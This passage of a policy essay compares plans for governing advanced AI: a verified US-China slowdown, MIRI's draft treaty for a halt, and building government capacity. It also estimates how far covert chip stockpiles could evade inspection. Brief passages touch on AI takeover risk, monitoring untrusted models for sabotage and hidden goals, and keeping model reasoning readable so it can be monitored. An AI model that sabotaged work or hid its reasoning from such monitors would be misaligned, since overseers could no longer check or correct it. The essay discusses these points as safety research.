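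Wide diffusion of AI mostly follows from the first two principles, because other companies can catch up if the leaders slow down and publish their methods. It is meant to prevent a few executives, or one president, from controlling all the most capable AI systems. But without a limit on the pace of AI development, it would enable more developers to start an intelligence explosion.

Reversibility, which means destroying the new data centres if the deal collapses, has no value on its own. It guards against the danger from chips built during the slowdown, so a government that adopted only this principle would have nothing to reverse.

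These differences suggest an order of priority for a government that can't get everything. A verified limit on pace and transparency would together provide most of the benefit, and would lead to a good deal of diffusion anyway. The more chips the agreement allows, the more reversibility matters.

### What a cheater could do with hidden chips

The plan does not require inspectors to find every chip. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could locate 98.5 percent. Astral Codex Ten supposes that China has hidden the other 1.5 percent and is using them to train the most dangerous military AI it can. The AI Futures team calculates that China would still need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and gain a decisive advantage. If researchers can solve alignment before then, the cheating may not matter much.

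A covert project would be slow because it would lack compute. In a reply to a reader of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a member of the team estimates that the project would have about one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading companies had before the deal, even if it had prepared its supply of illegal chips competently. It would also struggle to get help from the expert-level AI systems on legal sale, because monitors would notice customers using them for AI research.

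The AI Futures Project estimates that cutting compute by a factor of 10 makes an intelligence explosion 6 times slower, with an 80 percent confidence interval of 3.5 to 8. If the same relationship holds for larger and smaller cuts, a project with *r* times less compute takes about *r*^0.78 times as long, since 10^0.78 is about 6. A project with 30 times less compute would take about 14 times as long. In the story, the deal begins about a year before superintelligence would otherwise have arrived in 2030. An explosion that would have taken a leading company one year would take the covert project about 14 years.

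This is much simpler than the team's own model, but it gives a similar answer and makes it easy to see what happens if inspectors miss more chips. The table assumes the project stays secret and has algorithms as good as the leading companies had.

| Chips hidden, compared with the team's estimate | Compute disadvantage | Years needed, central estimate | Years needed if compute matters less | Years needed if compute matters more |
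|---|---|---|---|---|
| As estimated | 30 times | 14 | 6 | 22 |
| Twice as many | 15 times | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Three times as many | 10 times | 6 | 3.5 | 8 |
| Six times as many | 5 times | 3.5 | 2.4 | 4.3 |

The plan loses effectiveness gradually as inspection gets worse, because doubling the number of hidden chips cuts the time a covert project needs by about 40 percent rather than half. The safety margin is small, though. A deal that began in 2029 would have to last 11 years to reach 2040, and a project with 40 percent more chips than expected would finish within that time on the central estimate. If compute matters as little as it does at the low end of the team's range, even a project of the expected size would finish in about six years.

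Larger projects than the team's central case are quite possible. A commenter quotes the supplement on covert projects as saying that China could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute (also an 80 percent interval) without the United States getting unambiguous evidence. The hidden project described earlier, with the equivalent of 500,000 H100s, would hold 0.25 percent of the world's compute in 2029. If the factor of 30 refers to a project of that size, the top of the range is close to the last row of the table.

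On the same assumption, the claim that even the full 1.5 percent would take more than a decade looks optimistic. The factor of 30 would apply to that many chips only if a leading company had the equivalent of 90 million H100s, nearly half of the world's total, which seems too many for one company. The team says that its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that more work could significantly improve the analysis.

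The range also assumes that the United States carries out its side competently and that China begins diverting chips only one year before the deal. If China had been stockpiling smuggled chips for three years, or if American inspectors were short of staff, the project could be much larger.

A cheater could gain more from better algorithms than from extra chips. One of the plan's authors estimates that under total research transparency, a covert project could use about 38 percent of the progress that legal developers make. If only selected auditors saw the research and published redacted reports, that figure would fall to 24 percent, but the public would get only 40 percent of the information relevant to safety decisions, compared with 90 percent under total transparency. Near-total secrecy would cut the covert project's share to 7 percent but leave the public with almost none of that information.

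The team proposes regulating new algorithms and getting most of the progress from adding chips, because chips are harder for a cheater to steal than algorithms, which can be copied. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement thinks this misses the main danger, which is that researchers who can publish freely may discover a method efficient enough to build superhuman AI on modest hardware. A thirtyfold shortage of chips would then hardly matter. Alexander accepts a version of this problem, and says that agreements without trust become impossible once anyone can train a dangerous AI on hardware a university might own.

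Inspection also has to improve as the world builds more chips. In a world with the equivalent of 200 million H100s, governments must account for 99.5 percent of them to be sure that nobody is misusing more than a million. After the hundredfold growth in compute that Forethought describes, they would have to account for 99.995 percent, which includes checking what the declared data centres were actually doing.

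Time would help the inspectors in other ways. A ten-year covert project would have to stay hidden while its rivals develop better ways to find it. The team expects reliable lie detectors and more private auditing methods to make governments very confident by 2040 that no covert project exists. AI permitted under the agreement would also improve, so by the mid-2030s a cheater would face rivals who have expert-level AI systems to help defend them.

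One author puts the overall chance that a covert project overtakes the agreement, or threatens to and forces its members to respond, at around 20 percent. A colleague sees about a 50 percent chance that the agreement will break down or seriously weaken in its first ten years. A 20 percent risk is too high to call the plan cheat-proof, but low enough to make the agreement worth having for someone who expects an open race to end in disaster.

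### Plans for less political will

In a 2025 post, Greenblatt had already considered what to do if governments would not go this far, ranking four plans by how much political will each requires.

| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time available for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Several governments, through an international agreement | About ten years |
| B | The US government, which uses the country's lead | One to three years |
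| C | The leading company, which uses its own lead | Two to nine months |
| D | A small team with little support | Little or none |

*AI 2040* uses the same letters a little differently. Its Plan B includes sabotaging Chinese AI projects to protect the American lead. In its Plan C, the United States regulates its companies but never slows them by more than a few months, because it fears China would win. Its Plan D is the current race.

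Kokotajlo thinks alignment will probably take more than a year. If so, Plan C would usually allow too little time, and Plan B might or might not allow enough. Plan B's value would depend heavily on whether the US lead was one year or three, which the US government might not know until the lead was gone.

Some work would be useful under all four plans. Researchers can develop ways to get useful work out of AI systems they don't fully trust, for example by having one model check another's code for sabotage. A small team could use these methods on its own company's models under Plan D, and governments could require them everywhere under Plan A. Better tests for hidden goals would also help, as would protecting model weights from theft. If a rival steals a company's weights, the company loses the lead that would have let it slow down, and a treaty is harder to maintain if a covert project can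 start with stolen models.

Verification equipment, by contrast, is essential to Plan A but has little use if a single company is acting alone. A researcher who wants to be useful whatever happens might therefore avoid working on it, even though someone has to start a year or two before the political will exists.

The lower plans are good fallbacks if talks fail, but poor ones if a signed agreement later collapses. A president could offer China a deal and turn to Plan B or C if it refused. In the AI Futures Project's short scenarios for its other plans, talks fail because the United States won't let China verify American compliance. But after several years of Plan A, transparency would have helped Chinese companies catch up. If the agreement then collapsed, the United States might no longer have the lead that Plans B and C depend on. One commenter worries that the number of companies capable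 of building superintelligence would grow from a few to dozens.

Starting with Plan B could make a later agreement harder. If the United States had spent two years sabotaging Chinese data centres, China would have less reason to disclose where its remaining chips were. A government that hopes for an agreement should probably try to negotiate one first.

### A loose deal or none

Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt believes Plan A is "reasonably robust to partial or lower-quality implementation". Greenblatt thinks verification and strong transparency would help a lot even without the rest of the plan, and that governments could improve a badly made version over time. A deal like this might cover only the largest data centres and use a crude limit on training, with inspectors switching off any machines whose activity they could not identify.

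Another author estimates a 95 percent chance of a great future if governments carry out a ten-year version of Plan A well, and 20 percent if there is no slowdown. The same author gives 50 percent for a crude ten-year slowdown that only caps compute, with no exception for safety research. By these estimates, the crude deal adds 30 percentage points and the full plan adds 75, so the crude deal provides 40 percent of the benefit.

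These numbers are one person's judgement, and Kokotajlo is less hopeful about the full plan, giving it a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe. The numbers also assume that both slowdowns last ten years. They support the claim that Plan A would still help if its rules were crude, but they don't cover what would happen if it ended after three years. The person who made these estimates also thinks that a simple slowdown is probably better than nothing but could do harm, for instance by using up the political will for a better one.

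The AI Futures Project is interested in another version that limits AI mainly by limiting compute, which it says would be easier to enforce. This version would also leave fewer chips for a later race. One commenter on the announcement guesses that heavily restricting the chip supply could often gain 15 to 30 years.

The disadvantage of a strict limit on compute is that safe AI may need more chips. For example, a model that reasons in readable English is easier to monitor, but it may need more computing power to match one that reasons in a form people can't read. Plan A would ban the less readable method and use extra chips to make up the difference, which would be harder under a strict limit. The stricter version is probably better for governments with weak regulators, while Plan A makes more sense for governments that can tell safe research from dangerous research.

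Even a well-run deal would be a mistake if superintelligence were not coming soon, because the restrictions would have real downsides and prevent very little. Mowshowitz thinks superintelligence probably is coming soon, but says adopting Plan A would be a very large mistake if it were not going to arrive before 2050. Plan A is therefore more robust to cheating than to a wrong forecast, though governments could relax the rules if progress stalled.

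### Regulating at home first

In the published story, the United States negotiates with China before slowing its own companies. The day after publication, the AI Futures Project listed a "domestic-first" version among the alternatives it wanted someone to work out. The United States would first regulate its own companies strictly enough to reduce the risk of an AI takeover to an acceptable level, which the team says would require a long slowdown. Other countries might then do the same, making a treaty unnecessary. If they didn't, the United States would move on to Plan A. By the end of July, Kokotajlo had come to prefer this order, according to 80,000 Hours.

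The new order makes the plan more robust to failed diplomacy. The original plan achieves little until two rival governments agree, but the United States can start the new one alone. If China refused to join, American companies would still have safer practices and a regulator that could see what they were doing. The United States could also show Chinese officials a working inspection system and offer to let them verify it.

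The main risk is that China keeps advancing during an American slowdown. If Kokotajlo is wrong that Chinese progress depends on American progress, the United States would lose its lead in a long slowdown, and an agreement could also become less likely. In the original story, China's main reason to sign is that it is behind and would gain from an enforced tie. It would have less to gain if it had already caught up.

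Transparency is also riskier if the domestic stage comes first. If American companies published all their methods during that stage, Chinese developers could use them without accepting any limit in return. The United States could avoid this by giving auditors full access at first and delaying wider publication until the agreement with China. It could also start with a slowdown shorter than its lead and extend the slowdown only if Chinese progress also slowed.

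## The case for a complete halt reached in stages

The AI Futures Project's Plan A would let AI become as capable as the best human experts, but supporters of a complete halt would stop well short of that. They don't think anyone can predict which training run will produce a dangerous system, and they doubt that the AI researchers Plan A relies on would be both trustworthy and good enough to solve alignment.

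*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and their MIRI colleagues (2025), is a full draft treaty based on this view. The United States and China would lead a coalition that kept AI from becoming more capable, perhaps for decades, while people went on using existing models. The coalition might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had several years of success behind them and agreed on methods that would work for superintelligence.

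In the 2026 conference version, Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under the agreement the world would give up the benefits of better AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspectors might leak secrets, and industry and investors would lose money. They also see some risk that the agreement would help authoritarian governments, though less than the present course does.

### What the agreement would ban

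The main limits apply to the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that a developer uses to train a model.

| Training run | What governments would do |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | Allow it without notice |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Allow it only if American and Chinese inspectors at the site approve, and only with techniques on an official list |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Ban it, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
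| Above 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model | Ban it |

The upper limit is strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, used about four times that limit. Companies could keep selling access to larger models they had already trained, but could not improve them much.

Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to sit in a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24, the upper limit. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could reach that limit in under three hours. Inspectors could make such a site safer by connecting its chips with slow cables, because training with current methods needs much more bandwidth than running a finished model. If inspectors still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have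 to switch them off.

The most controversial part is a ban on research. It would cover more efficient ways to train general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across scattered chips, alternatives to machine learning, and better AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, could continue. The authors say they dislike restricting research but can't see how a limit on compute would last without the ban. They cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and anyone with 16 unmonitored chips could train it in a week.

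Checking compliance with the research ban would be difficult. The authors estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough for governments to interview many of them and keep track of where they work. Spies would probably notice a large secret effort, but they could easily miss a few people testing a new idea on ordinary computers.

The draft also controls training much more than the use of existing models. Its assessment in August 2025, now more than a year old, was that existing models were not obviously capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence by doing research. If models already in use can do much of the work of improving AI, inspectors would have to monitor what people ask them to do, which would be more intrusive and might not be feasible.

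### Catching and stopping violators

Members would rely on their own satellites and intelligence services, and offer asylum to whistleblowers. They could also request inspections of suspicious sites, up to 20 a year in any one country, and the host would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in.

The inspection rule has a serious gap because the United States and China could each veto inspections on their own territory. An Executive Council must approve each inspection by consensus, and those two countries would be its first members. A veto would look suspicious, and the two countries could still spy on each other, but the treaty's best tool for finding hidden chips might not work against the countries most able to hide them.

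If a country started building superintelligence, the others would normally begin with sanctions and visa bans. They could then sabotage its computers or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. The members would agree in advance not to treat a proportionate attack of this kind as aggression. Before leaving, a country would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment.

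A nuclear power that had decided to leave seems unlikely to accept that last condition. The paper notes that North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built weapons despite sanctions. It also mentions stronger safeguards, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips, but the draft does not include them. If engineers could make such switches reliable, the switches would do more to limit the damage from a collapse than a promise to surrender chips later.

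### Why one project may be enough

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is generally credited with limiting the number of nuclear states, although India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea built weapons anyway. That counts as a partial success because the world has survived four more nuclear powers. Supporters of a halt do not expect it to survive a similar failure with superintelligence. The talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* presents this as the reason for a global treaty, since a system built anywhere would threaten everyone.

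A simple model shows when this argument holds. Suppose *n* capable developers remain outside the halt, and each independently has a probability *p* of building a superintelligence that nobody can control. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

The table gives this risk for a world with ten capable developers, using invented values of *p*.

| Chance that each developer outside causes a disaster | No halt | Halt covers eight of ten | Halt covers nine of ten |
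|---|---|---|---|
| 3 percent | 26 percent | 6 percent | 3 percent |
| 30 percent | 97 percent | 51 percent | 30 percent |
| 90 percent | almost 100 percent | 99 percent | 90 percent |

Covering eight developers removes more than three-quarters of the risk in the top row, about half in the middle row and almost none in the bottom row. The halt is therefore a threshold plan only if each remaining developer is likely to cause a disaster. MIRI's view is close to the bottom row, partly because it looks decades ahead. A developer that would probably fail within two years has many more chances over thirty.

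The model exaggerates the threshold if followers depend on the leaders, as Kokotajlo thinks China does, because *p* then falls for everyone outside the halt when the leaders stop. Scher and colleagues accept that a partial halt would gain some time. They estimate that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a US-China pause without global enforcement might last a couple of years before someone else caught up. They consider this far too short for alignment research, but someone who expects alignment to take three years would value the same delay much more.

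### What each stage would leave behind

Because no government is ready for the full agreement, the paper describes a possible path to it in six stages. It doesn't assess how useful each stage would be if the process stopped there, so the last column of the table is an inference from what the stages contain.

| Stage | What governments would do | What would remain if they stopped there |
|---|---|---|
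| 1 | The US and China promise not to be first to use AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They start tracking chips and developing verification tools. | Better records and some early tools, but no limit on AI |
| 2 | They set up secure communication channels, exchange confidential yearly reports on important AI systems, and give notice of large training runs. | Less risk of misreading each other, and a partial map of data centres |
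| 3 | They negotiate the limits and test ways to check how chips are used. | Tested verification, but still no limit in force |
| 4 | They put the agreement into effect. | A halt for as long as the agreement lasts |
| 5 | Countries work on alignment and on the social and political dangers of superintelligence. | Knowledge that would make a later attempt safer |
| 6 | They build superintelligence with the safeguards they have developed. | The result the plan was meant to reach |

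Almost all the direct reduction in risk would come in stage four. The first three stages would mostly have enabling value, especially stage three, because working verification would also help a looser agreement such as Plan A. If the process stopped at stage one, the two sides would have a promise about cyberattacks that they couldn't easily verify, and research that either could have done alone.

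The early stages could also do some harm. A government might learn from the yearly reports in stage two that it was further behind than it had thought, and speed up. In stage three, companies would know that a strict limit was coming and might rush to finish their largest training runs first. Governments would have a similar reason to hide chips before inspectors arrived. Negotiators could reduce this danger by setting a temporary cap just above the largest training run so far while they worked out the final limits. The cap would also make stage three somewhat useful on its own.

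Alignment research shouldn't have to wait for stage five. The plan includes some money for safety research in stage one, and more funding at that stage would still be useful if the negotiations failed.

Once the agreement took effect, the search for existing chips would also proceed in stages. Authorities would start monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Finding the smallest clusters would take two years, although the draft text gives countries only 120 days. Under the proposal's own timetable, then, the agreement would be only partly implemented at first.

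This part of the plan would still help if it were only partly completed. If the search stopped after ten days, someone with an unmonitored cluster of 1,000 H100s could reach the banned level of training in 12 days. If it stopped after 100 days, the largest unmonitored cluster would need about four months. Most chips are in a small number of large facilities, so the search would cover most of them in the first ten days.

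### Steps that don't need an agreement

Scher and colleagues also list measures that governments could take immediately. Many are the modest measures discussed earlier, including chip tracking, government testing of models and better security at AI companies. Emergency plans for AI incidents would be worth having even without a treaty, but research on verification would be useful mainly if a treaty followed.

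The paper suggests, among other things, that governments should not build secret data centres. It says large ones probably don't exist yet. If either country built one and the other found out, every later declaration would be harder to believe, so restraint now could be worth more than an extra year of verification research.

Two other proposals could backfire. The plan would keep chipmaking in a small group of countries, which would make a halt easier to enforce but give excluded countries a reason to build their own chip factories. It would also have AI companies tell officials privately about important advances. These reports would give a cautious government more warning, but might convince a competitive one that it could win the AI race.

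### Plan S and the danger of waiting

*AI 2040* includes a similar halt, Plan S, as an alternative to its main proposal, Plan A. In Plan S, governments have stopped research on more capable AI worldwide by 2030, though existing data centres and models keep running. American and Chinese auditors work inside each other's AI projects, and research on better algorithms has become as taboo as human cloning. *AI 2040* expects this to slow progress at least tenfold. It is sympathetic to Plan S, which it considers simpler than Plan A and harder to get wrong.

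Plan A's main objection to a complete halt is that it could plausibly collapse within ten years. One of its authors says such agreements often broke down in the team's war games. Developers might then resume the race with a stockpile of unused chips or in the middle of a war, after ten years in which safety researchers had only weak AI systems to study.

Even at a tenth of the normal speed, ten years would allow a year's worth of progress. If Plan S began as late as the deal in the main story, about a year before superintelligence was due, slowed progress by only the tenfold minimum, and collapsed after ten years, it could leave the world on the verge of superintelligence. Starting several years earlier would leave a much larger margin, which is one reason to prefer a prompt halt.

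MIRI's draft partly addresses the problem of accumulated chips. It would let the Executive Council limit annual chip production, so that a country could not build up a large stock and then leave. MIRI also considered shutting down the chip industry, but decided that the extra warning time was not clearly worth losing so much useful computing, because it thinks inspectors could monitor the chips.

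Some supporters would use a long halt to make human researchers more intelligent, and one of Plan A's authors likes the idea. One person working on cognitive enhancement expects genetic engineering of embryos to succeed within a couple of decades, and adult enhancement to be much harder. The children would need another twenty years or so to become researchers, so the halt might have to last forty years. Plan S says a halt could collapse within about ten.

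Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse. They accept that using early AI systems to solve alignment might work for a very cautious developer, but call it "an irresponsible gamble". The systems might be too weak to solve the problem, or might become capable enough only once they were no longer safe to use. The disagreement is hard to settle in advance because the best evidence about whether such systems could help safely would come from building them.

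### A slowdown plus a few more steps

In an online exchange with someone who helped write Plan A, a supporter of the halt argued that the two camps are exaggerating their differences. Both camps expect governments to adopt either plan in stages, starting with whatever cooperation they can get. A government that had carried out all of Plan A would need only two or three more steps to reach a complete halt, so it makes little sense to call Plan A realistic and the halt impossible.

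The Plan A author answered that a halt also has to end somehow. If an international body later approves more capable AI, the world will be back in something like Plan A, but with less safety research done. The author conceded that a halt might be only slightly harder to achieve politically. It might even appeal more to people who dislike new technology, because Plan A involves automating much of the economy.

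The supporter of the halt is right about the first steps. Both plans start by finding chips, tracking new ones and building verification equipment. A campaigner who works on any of these can choose between the plans later.

The argument is weaker for the later steps. Plan A would publish AI research, much of which MIRI's agreement would ban. After five years of publication, a government that wanted to move from Plan A to a halt could not make the rest of the world forget the published methods, and there would be many more data centres. The two plans stop being compatible once governments start publishing the research or allow a large expansion of compute, so an undecided government should delay both steps.

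### Coalitions without the United States or China

Scher and colleagues think any agreement needs both leading powers, and they expect a coalition that includes both to attract nearly every other country. Members would get access to chips and AI services, while outsiders would face export controls and possibly sanctions. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Plan A would similarly include every country that controls a major AI programme or part of the chip supply chain.

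A coalition without China could still hold 92 percent of the world's compute, by the shares that Forethought takes from *AI 2040*. It could also include the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines, and Taiwan's TSMC, which makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors. But China's 8 percent would be about 16 million H100s in 2029, more than 30 times the size of the covert project described earlier. If the coalition halted completely, its export controls could slow China but would probably not stop it. Its members would do better to put their own data centres under inspection, go no faster than they needed to stay ahead, and invite China to join on the same terms.

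A coalition without the United States would hold at most 20 percent of the compute. It could in principle refuse to supply American companies with chips and chipmaking machines, which would soon hurt them because AI chips last only a few years. But Taiwan relies on American support against China, so it would be very unlikely to join.

If a major power stayed out of the halt, force would not make up for its absence. Threatening to bomb data centres might deter a small country, but attacking American or Chinese ones would risk nuclear war.

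If the United States and China both refused, the other countries would hold about 12 percent of the compute and could not enforce a halt. They could still develop verification equipment and protect whistleblowers. They could also offer sites for American and Chinese data centres. MIRI's paper mentions this as a way to discourage withdrawal, because the host could seize or destroy the chips if their owner left the agreement. The members could write strict limits that took effect only once both powers had joined, just as some past treaties have required a minimum number of participants. They would then avoid halting their own development while the leading developers continued, and would have an agreement ready if the two powers changed their minds.

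## The case for building government capacity and keeping options open

A slowdown or a halt commits governments years in advance to a view of how capable AI should become. Some people doubt that anyone can choose well that early. They expect events to overtake any detailed plan, so they would focus on building governments' capacity to recognize whatever dangers arise and respond competently.

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, make the fullest case for this. Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, want governments to avoid overregulating for now and spend heavily on the information, staff and legal powers they would need to regulate well later. They start from four assumptions:

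1. Transformative AI, which would change society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, may arrive within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what it will be able to do, what good or harm will follow, or how best to govern it.
3. A technology this powerful, with military uses, will inevitably need some government oversight.
4. Governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight, so they can't wait until the technology exists.

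A preview version of Winter and Bullock's essay included a fifth assumption, that the benefits of transformative AI will probably outweigh its risks. The published essay drops it, so someone who expects disaster can accept the premises too. But the optimism still affects the conclusion. The authors prefer the rule of thumb that new technologies usually do more good than harm, which is part of why they would hold off on strict rules.

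### Neither the market nor strict precaution

Libertarian writers such as Adam Thierer would leave AI to existing laws and voluntary standards. Winter and Bullock have some sympathy with this view because they think excessive regulation of nuclear power kept dirtier fuels in use and probably led to hundreds of thousands of early deaths from air pollution. But nobody would let private citizens buy nuclear weapons, and if AI becomes comparably important to armies, governments will eventually intervene. An unprepared government is likely to regulate harshly or incompetently, so AI companies have their own reasons to want a capable regulator.

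At the other extreme, a strict precautionary principle would ban an activity until its developer proved it safe. Winter and Bullock object that this ignores the harm regulation can do. They accept milder versions that weigh the harms of regulating against the harms of not regulating. They don't go further even for the risk of extinction, arguing that authoritarian states would continue the research and that powerful AI might prevent some other catastrophe, such as a pandemic. The first reason counts against a pause by democracies alone, but much less against Plan A or MIRI's halt, which both include China.

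Advocates of this approach also doubt that regulators can predict technology well enough to write detailed rules early. For example, the US Congress passed a law on home audio taping in 1992, and personal computers made most of it obsolete almost immediately.

### What governments would build

The first step is to require reports from AI companies. Under President Biden, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required about five companies to report their safety test results and security measures. Winter and Bullock estimate that complying would have taken each company one email every few months. The government dropped the proposal after President Trump revoked the order behind it. Winter and Bullock would like Congress or the administration to bring back a similar requirement, publish whatever isn't sensitive, and later add audits.

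They also want definitions that officials can update. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, one of the best reasoning models of its time. The final training run for its base model apparently cost less than $6 million. Legislators would have needed a new bill to change the threshold, while an agency could have changed it much faster. That flexibility would also let a lax agency raise the threshold until the rule covered almost nobody, so a law could reasonably make definitions easier to tighten than to loosen.

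The rest of the list includes whistleblower protections, a permanent legal basis for the federal testing centre CAISI, and security standards that companies must meet to win federal contracts. Companies would also get assurances that sharing safety information with each other does not break competition law. Congress would override state AI laws only after deciding what federal rules should replace them. In 2025 it nearly overrode them first, through a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

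Winter and Bullock think hiring matters most. They want governments to employ more experts than they currently need, and suggest a reserve of private-sector specialists whom officials could call on in an emergency. Britain gives its AI Security Institute about ten times as much money as CAISI gets, but Winter and Bullock think even that is far too little.

The strategy is "radical" because of how much its proponents would spend. They would fund a measure with a 95 percent chance of achieving nothing and a 5 percent chance of improving how the transition goes. They accept those odds only if all the measure takes is public money and political effort, and they would be much more careful about measures that slow innovation.

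Most of these capacities would help even if governments built only some of them, though they do depend on one another. If Congress required reports but never funded the staff to read them, officials would know little more than they do now. A team of experts with no right to information from companies would be somewhat more useful, because it could still study released models and advise other agencies. A government with a limited budget should therefore probably hire experts before it requires reports.

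### What waiting depends on

Holding off on strict rules makes sense only if governments are likely to notice a danger in time. Suppose strict rules are worth *b* points if AI proves dangerous and cost the equivalent of *c* points if it doesn't. Let *p* be the chance that AI is dangerous, and *q* the chance that a prepared government recognizes the danger and acts in time. Adopting the rules now is worth *pb* − (1 − *p*)*c*, while waiting is worth *pqb*. Waiting is therefore better when

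*q* > 1 − (1 − *p*)*c* / (*pb*)

With invented values of 40 for *b* and 15 for *c*, someone who puts the chance of danger at 30 percent should wait if the government has more than a 12.5 percent chance of acting in time. Someone who puts the chance of danger at 60 percent should wait only if the government's chance of acting in time is above 75 percent. This calculation leaves out false alarms, which would weaken the case for waiting, and the possibility that early rules would be badly written, which would strengthen it.

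A more capable government is better at enforcing strict rules if they come now and more likely to act in time if they come later, so it helps both people who want those rules now and people who would wait. This supports Winter and Bullock's claim that people who want stricter policies should also back the ones Winter and Bullock propose. It doesn't support their advice to delay strict rules, which depends on how likely the danger is and how much warning there will be.

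Winter and Bullock's fourth assumption, that capacity takes years to build, makes the timing difficult. If Kokotajlo's median estimate is right, a programme that began when their essay appeared in April 2026 would have less than three years before AI research is fully automated. They accept that preparation may no longer be enough if transformative AI is imminent and serious dangers are appearing.

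### What rival plans have in common

A government that doesn't know which plan it will eventually choose can start with whatever several plans need. The November 2025 brief from CSET sets out a method for identifying those shared needs. It compares five proposals from OpenAI, a group of civil society organisations, a team of researchers, the California legislature and members of Congress. For each proposal, CSET's analysts asked why it would govern AI, what it would govern, who would do the governing, and how.

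They then compared the answers to find out what has to be true for each proposal to work. For example, a plan that relies on outside auditors works only if auditors with the necessary skills and access exist.

| What the proposals assume | How many of the five assume it |
|---|---|
| Companies, users and governments share information | 5 |
| Standards or frameworks for managing risk are necessary | 5 |
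| The government has enough technical staff for tasks such as setting standards | 4 |
| Outside auditors can examine AI systems | 4 |
| Incident reporting frameworks are necessary | 3 |
| Preventing the theft of models is effective | 3 |

Some of these conditions don't hold yet. CSET cites research showing that auditors often lack independence and work to poorly defined standards. A government that fixed these problems would make four of the five proposals more practical without choosing between them. CSET also warns that several plans may rely on the same small group of auditors, who couldn't do all the work if governments adopted those plans together.

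The number of proposals that share an assumption is weak evidence of its importance. They may share it because it is uncontroversial, or because they are all wrong in the same way. CSET also left out the question of when to govern because the proposals rarely discussed it, so its comparison can't show which of them would still work if started late.

None of the five proposals is a US-China slowdown or a global halt. Asking the same questions about Plan A and MIRI's draft agreement would add two items missing from Winter and Bullock's list: records of where chips are and equipment to verify how they are used. Winter and Bullock may have left these out because they think a treaty banning frontier AI development would be bad policy. But a government could do everything on their list and still have no good way to verify a deal with China. The equipment would take time to prepare and put little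 burden on AI companies, so it seems to belong in a strategy for keeping options open.

### Laws that survive a hostile administration

Most of the capacity that Winter and Bullock want would be in the executive branch, in agencies that answer to the president. Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* considers what happens if the executive branch itself fails. It applies the idea of graceful degradation to statutes. A well-designed law would keep some of its effect under a president who opposed it or officials who couldn't carry it out. Biden's executive order on AI had no such protection, and Trump rescinded it in his first week.

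Asterisk's main example is Senator Grassley's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill. Under the bill, an employee punished for reporting a danger would first complain to the Labor Department. If the department issued no final decision within 180 days, and the employee had not caused the delay in bad faith, the employee could sue the employer in federal court and have a jury decide. Employees who won would get their jobs back, twice their lost pay with interest, and damages that covered their legal costs. Employers could not use a contract to remove these rights or force the dispute into private arbitration first.

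The deadline guards against an administration that delays acting on complaints, but, as Asterisk concedes, it does less to stop a department from quickly ruling against the employee for bad reasons.

A similar law on money laundering suggests how hard this would be. OSHA, the part of the Labor Department that investigates complaints under that law, sets out the same 180-day route to court in *District court jurisdiction of retaliation complaints*. Either side can appeal OSHA's findings to an administrative judge, who holds a fresh hearing, and a review board can then examine the judge's decision (OSHA, 2025). If the department handled AI complaints the same way, an investigator's hasty rejection would not be final once the employee appealed, and a hostile department would have to rush the complaint through every stage in 180 days.

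| What the Labor Department does | What the employee can still do |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Sue the employer after 180 days and have a jury trial |
| Rejects the complaint quickly at the first stage | Appeal within the department, then sue if there is still no final decision after 180 days |
| Issues a bad final decision within 180 days | Ask a court to review the decision, but not start a new case under the 180-day rule |

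Asterisk points out that even in the last case, the administration has to take an official position that others can criticize. But an employee who couldn't afford to appeal could still lose because of a rushed rejection.

The bill protects an employee who gives a warning but does not require anyone to act on it. If the responsible agency ignored the danger, the employee could get around a hostile administration by taking the same information to a member of Congress. The bill lists members of Congress as protected recipients, but not journalists.

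Half a year is a long time in AI development, and a lawsuit would take longer. The law would therefore have to help mainly before any dispute arises, by discouraging companies from punishing employees and giving employees enough confidence to speak. The bill has not yet become law. Legal 500 reports that Grassley tried and failed in late September 2026 to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block.

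### Technical help for Congress and the states

Asterisk also recommends building expertise outside the executive branch. From 1972 to 1995, Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment, which gave members nonpartisan advice on scientific questions. Members now rely heavily on lobbyists, federal agencies and a small group of outside experts. A new office could check a company's claims about its model or advise on where to set a compute threshold. About three years ago, senators from both parties introduced a bill to revive the office. This proposal may be one of the easier ones to pass, because it has had support from both parties and strengthens Congress as a whole.

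Even a small version would be useful, since a few good advisers could help a committee avoid a badly written definition. But the original office closed because Congress stopped funding it. Establishing an office by law protects it better from a new president than from a legislature that wants to save money.

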